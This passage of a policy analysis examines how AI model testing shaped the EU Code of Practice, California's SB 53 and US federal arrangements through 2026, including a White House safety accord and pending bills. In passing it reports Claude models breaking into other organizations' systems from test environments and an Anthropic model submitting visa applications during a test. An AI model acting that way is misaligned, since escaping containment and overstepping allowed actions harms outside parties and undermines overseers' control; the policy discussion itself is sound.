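A signatory must send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One is a safety framework, similar to a scaling policy, that must meet the Code's criteria. The other is a report on each model, normally due by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and include its test results, any outside evaluators' reports and a description of its safeguards. GovAI notes that signatories must also describe how they intend the model to behave. They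 must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

These requirements address several failures of voluntary testing. Under the Code, the regulator would normally have had a detailed account of Google's tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model launched. The Code requires testing by independent outsiders, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It treats 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most tests, much longer than evaluators have usually had. The public gains less, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish at most a summary.

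#### Enforcement in late 2026

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

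This is a real but limited exception to the ControlAI adviser's claim that no law lets anyone act on a bad result. A company doesn't need permission to launch, so the Commission would have to build a case while people were already using the model. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it would be willing to withdraw a popular American product.

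### Did testing make the laws possible, or did companies write them?

All of these laws require things that companies already did. This could mean that testing gave legislators something workable to require, or that companies got the state to approve their existing habits. The two explanations predict different departures from company practice. If companies wrote the standard, the laws would require little that companies were not already doing, and would omit whatever companies had promised but did not want to be held to.

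| What leading developers did by mid-2025 | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Most published a safety policy | Required, with contents largely up to the company | Required, with criteria for the contents |
| Most tested before release, and some published little | Must publish a summary of the results | Must test, and send the results to the regulator |
| Many used outside testers, often for a few days | Must say how far they did so | Required, with exceptions |
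| Several promised not to release models without adequate safeguards | Binding only while the company's own policy says so | Must judge the risk acceptable before release |

California fits the second explanation fairly well. SB 53 made publication mandatory but left most of the substance to the companies. Its two additions, fines for dishonesty and reports on internal use, are useful but easy to comply with. The personal connections also support this explanation, though weakly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's task force and contributed to the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. But another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. Because the field has few experts, some would move to companies and others to government whoever wrote the law.

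The EU Code fits the first explanation better. It builds on company practice but requires more, especially on outside testing. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code went far beyond the Act, which would be odd if the industry had written it to suit itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, perhaps because they already did much of what it required.

The EU's experience also suggests that a law based on company practice need not be weak. California and the EU could draw on the same policies, tests and outside evaluators, and testing supplied much of the content of the rules in both places. Politics determined how much of that content became compulsory. The EU got more out of it because it already had a binding statute and a regulator to enforce it, and it didn't face a possible veto from a governor whose state was home to 32 leading AI companies.

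It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had tested. Legislators could still have passed a shutdown requirement or a liability rule, since neither depends much on capability tests. Anything like the Code would have been hard to write, because there would have been no scaling policies to improve on. If the evaluators had spent those years campaigning instead, Newsom might have faced more pressure to sign SB 1047. But the bill had already passed both houses easily, and it failed because Newsom, who did not answer to the evaluators or their donors, vetoed it.

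Company practice will continue to shape the EU's rules. Charnock and colleagues point out that under the Code, "appropriate" access for outside evaluators can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If developers keep giving evaluators only a few days of access through a chat window, they can argue that this is best practice. Anthropic's decision to let METR work inside the company could raise the standard for everyone, including Anthropic. A company that understands this has a reason to give more access if it wants to burden its competitors, but less if it thinks it might later want to change its mind.

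## Federal testing agreements in the United States and the 2026 accord

The US government made frontier developers report their test results before California or the European Union required anything similar, but it dropped the requirement less than fifteen months later. Since then, federal policy has relied on agreements that companies are free to leave, a voluntary review before release, and an accord that President Trump calls "morally binding".

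### The reporting duty of 2023

The seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. Eight more companies joined that September.

President Biden's executive order followed on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's files and the results of safety tests. But the order gave the government no new power to stop a release, so a developer with an alarming result could report it and launch anyway. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports routine but never finalized it.

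According to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules, including this order, within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The repeal is a rough experiment. If companies had been testing mainly because the order made them report, they should have tested less in 2025. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI added their safeguards against biological weapons that year. Their own scaling policies and the approach of the EU's rules may have kept them testing. The repeal seems to have reduced the government's information more than the public's safeguards.

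### From safety institute to CAISI

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could only advise.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new center was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, focusing on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models.

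The administration disliked AI regulation but kept the tests. This fits both the reassurance account, since it would have had little reason to object to tests that restrained nobody, and the friction account, since officials evidently thought the results were worth having. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI signed further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

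### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump had planned to sign an order on government review of new models at a ceremony with technology executives on May 21. He called it off because he disliked the text, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". O'Brien could not immediately tell how much that version differed from the one Trump eventually signed.

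David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review might become compulsory in practice. Sacks apparently feared that once the government had a working review, it could easily start requiring one. If voluntary testing mainly headed off laws, opponents of regulation should have welcomed it. Defenders of evaluators also predict that voluntary review will lead to a requirement, and they hope it does.

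Trump signed the final version of the order without a ceremony on June 2. It lets developers give the government up to 30 days before release to examine their most advanced models for national security risks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The order states that it does not create a licensing system, and the White House added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

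Thirty days is much more than the few days that outside evaluators have often had, though some people in the industry had expected a longer review. But it is a maximum, so a company could take part and still give the government very little time.

#### The link to Mythos Preview

O'Brien reports that plans for the order followed the Mythos announcement. The timing alone doesn't show that the announcement caused them, but there is other evidence that it did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model's apparent ability to find software flaws. The White House then described the order as a way for developers to share "cutting-edge cyber models" so that the government could protect critical infrastructure. If officials had been responding to general worries about AI,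 they would probably have written an order less specific to hacking.

The administration's change of position also makes the evidence more convincing. In January 2025 it abolished a duty to report test results, and seventeen months later it asked to examine models itself. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

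Officials may also have wanted a review process to gain some leverage over Anthropic, a company they disliked. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. But this motive doesn't explain why bankers needed an urgent warning. Mythos Preview's hacking results were probably the main cause of the June order, and they are the best American example of a dangerous capability finding that changed federal policy. Anthropic had produced the finding itself, and the British government's AISI had confirmed much of it.

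### The private framework of August

On August 4 the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how it would handle frontier models. That month it finalized the testing framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

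Some secrecy is reasonable, because the June order has the NSA develop classified tests of hacking ability, and publishing those tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to do well on them. But that risk is a poor reason to hide which models the government reviews, how long the reviews take, or what happens when a model does badly. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the framework was still secret in October, when two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it.

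The secrecy also makes it hard to say how voluntary the reviews are. Ten days after signing an order that rejected licensing, the administration issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5, and in September it asked developers to delay AISI's access to new models. That month Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A company deciding whether to volunteer a model has good reason to consider that power.

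### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed to CAISI's tests in May. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why the accord's name uses the term and why CAISI later became CAISSI.

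The companies made four commitments, whose wording Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes:

1. Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not break into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
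3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the monitoring works.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all these people and make sure that problems get fixed.

Only the first commitment is directly about models, and the other three are about supervising it. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, so a weak control could meet that standard. The accord sets no capability threshold and does not say when a company should hold a model back.

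The accord does cover training, which matters because several of the summer's worst incidents involved unreleased models. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the promise about hacking with disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents too.

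Testing therefore contributed to the accord in a way neither account predicts. Tests in which companies failed to contain their models caused some of the incidents that alarmed politicians.

| Federal arrangement | What developers do | Compulsory? | What should follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test internally and with outside experts before release, and publish reports | No | Not specified |
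| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report test results to the government | Yes, until January 2025 | Nothing beyond the report |
| Agreements with the institute and CAISI, from August 2024 | Let government testers examine new models | No | Testers can give advice |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before release | No | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
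| Accord, September 2026 | Monitor models, and have staff, outsiders and directors check the monitoring | No | The company fixes the problem |

The accord is stronger than the earlier arrangements in one respect, because it explicitly says that somebody should act on a bad result. But it has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Introducing the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the accord depends partly on outside auditors. He added that agencies such as the Justice Department and the FBI would catch people who misused the models.

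#### The task force and its deadlines

The administration set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October the task force told companies to report rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The directive was a response to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman.

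On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: hacking, biological threats and loss of control over models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the signatories. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for their technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

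The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has broken its promise, but their order is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. The auditors also have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already invited evaluators to work inside their companies, so the December deadline may mean little extra work for them and more for signatories without similar arrangements.

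#### The auditor's objection and Cato's qualified support

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a few controls, or might have helped design them. Customers could then mistake a narrow, favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

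Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so strict rules about who qualifies would probably bring it business. The criticism is still right. It describes how the third commitment could reassure people without telling them much, which is already a problem with system cards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, was more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato generally prefers voluntary arrangements to government rules, so its approval is weak evidence that the accord will work. Cato's analyst had been warier of the June order, warning that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the reviews against companies it was clashing with,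 such as Anthropic. That worry looked more reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown ten days later.

### The bills pending in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

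| Proposal | Testing and oversight | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations set up by the new regulator | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluations, with government approval needed before release | Creates a full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside the companies | Makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

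All three address the ControlAI adviser's main complaint, since a bad result could stop a release. MONITOR does this most clearly because the developer would need permission before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would require the kind of inside access that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer voluntarily, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time given that AISI has seen hacking ability double in less than five.

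Revisions to the FRONTIER Act also show how far the debate has moved. The bipartisan version of July 2026 already included independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size. Its sponsors presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The July version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, whereas the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

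Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the biggest change would be that developers get a published process instead of an unpublished one. Anthropic asked for such a process after the Fable 5 shutdown.

### Whether the accord replaces law or prepares it

Mascellino reports that the accord mentions its steps might one day become law, but the companies accept them whether or not that happens. This wording is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments, in which companies expected regulation to take over.

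The signatories and the president's allies described the accord differently. Zuckerberg and Amodei both said "this is a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, concludes that Sacks was treating the matter as settled. Sacks could consistently oppose the May order and welcome the September accord, because the accord lets the companies choose their own auditors and gives the government no new power.

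House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to offering the accord instead of a law. After the White House meeting, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. He praised the industry's statement of principles, with its layers of internal and external review, and did not describe what a bill should contain (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). This is the kind of evidence that supports the reassurance account, because Johnson largely controls which bills reach the House floor.

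But Johnson had favored waiting two weeks earlier, before the accord gave him a better argument for it. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on September 15, arguing that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Congress was not moving quickly then either. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

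On the day the accord was signed, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have required developers to give a new federal safety board access to their models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill. His reported reasons were that it gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws, and that America was in a race with China. He did not say that the accord had made the bill unnecessary, and he was working on another bill about catastrophic risk.

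Other senators saw voluntary testing as a starting point for legislation. Josh Hawley, a Republican, was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it". His bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a program to test advanced AI. Thom Tillis, another Republican, wanted the industry to work out rules it could operate under, some of which Congress could then codify. These statements are better evidence for the friction account than the claims in the ControlAI essay's comment thread, because they show legislators themselves describing existing tests as the basis for a law.

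Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading toward the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. That is a good reason not to rely on the accord for long, even if the people who signed it meant well.

#### Companies asking for rules

The companies are not simply trying to avoid regulation. Technology executives were publicly asking for it by mid-September, while Trump and Congress held back, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). An executive who has watched the government force a competitor's product offline might sincerely prefer a statute to an official's discretion.

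However, a company can also ask for a law in order to avoid a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it even harder legally to stop a dangerous release, and could forestall better legislation. The three December proposals show that it had not yet done so. If Hashim is right, the draft may threaten strong regulation more than the accord does, because Congress can more easily dismiss a voluntary promise as inadequate than reopen a law it has just passed.

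### An administration that opposed rules anyway

Trump would probably have opposed mandatory rules even if nobody had tested a model. He repealed Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, long before the results that alarmed Washington in 2026. He rejected the May draft because of competition with China. In September he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. None of these reasons depends on test results or on companies' safety practices. His answer when asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, "Because they're outstanding people", wasn't about evaluations either.

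When test results visibly influenced this administration, they pushed it toward more oversight. It had abolished reports, but it later requested early access, most likely because of the hacking results for Mythos Preview. If nobody had tested the model, the government might have learned what the model could do only after someone had used it to harm people. Officials would then have been under more pressure to legislate.

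A larger public campaign might have changed the politics, as the ControlAI adviser could reply. But it would have had to change Trump's mind or win over a large share of his party, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

This limits how much harm the accord can have done so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a binding federal testing law had a 5% chance of passing in 2026 without the accord. Even if the accord removed that chance, the loss would be only 5 percentage points. If the chance under the next Congress would be 40% without the accord, but the accord leads enough members to wait that it falls to 30%, the loss is 10 points. The greater danger is that future legislators who would otherwise support a law accept the accord as a substitute.

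The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February. If the signatories keep to their schedule, members of the new Congress will know by then that each company has hired an auditor, but they may not have any audits to read yet.
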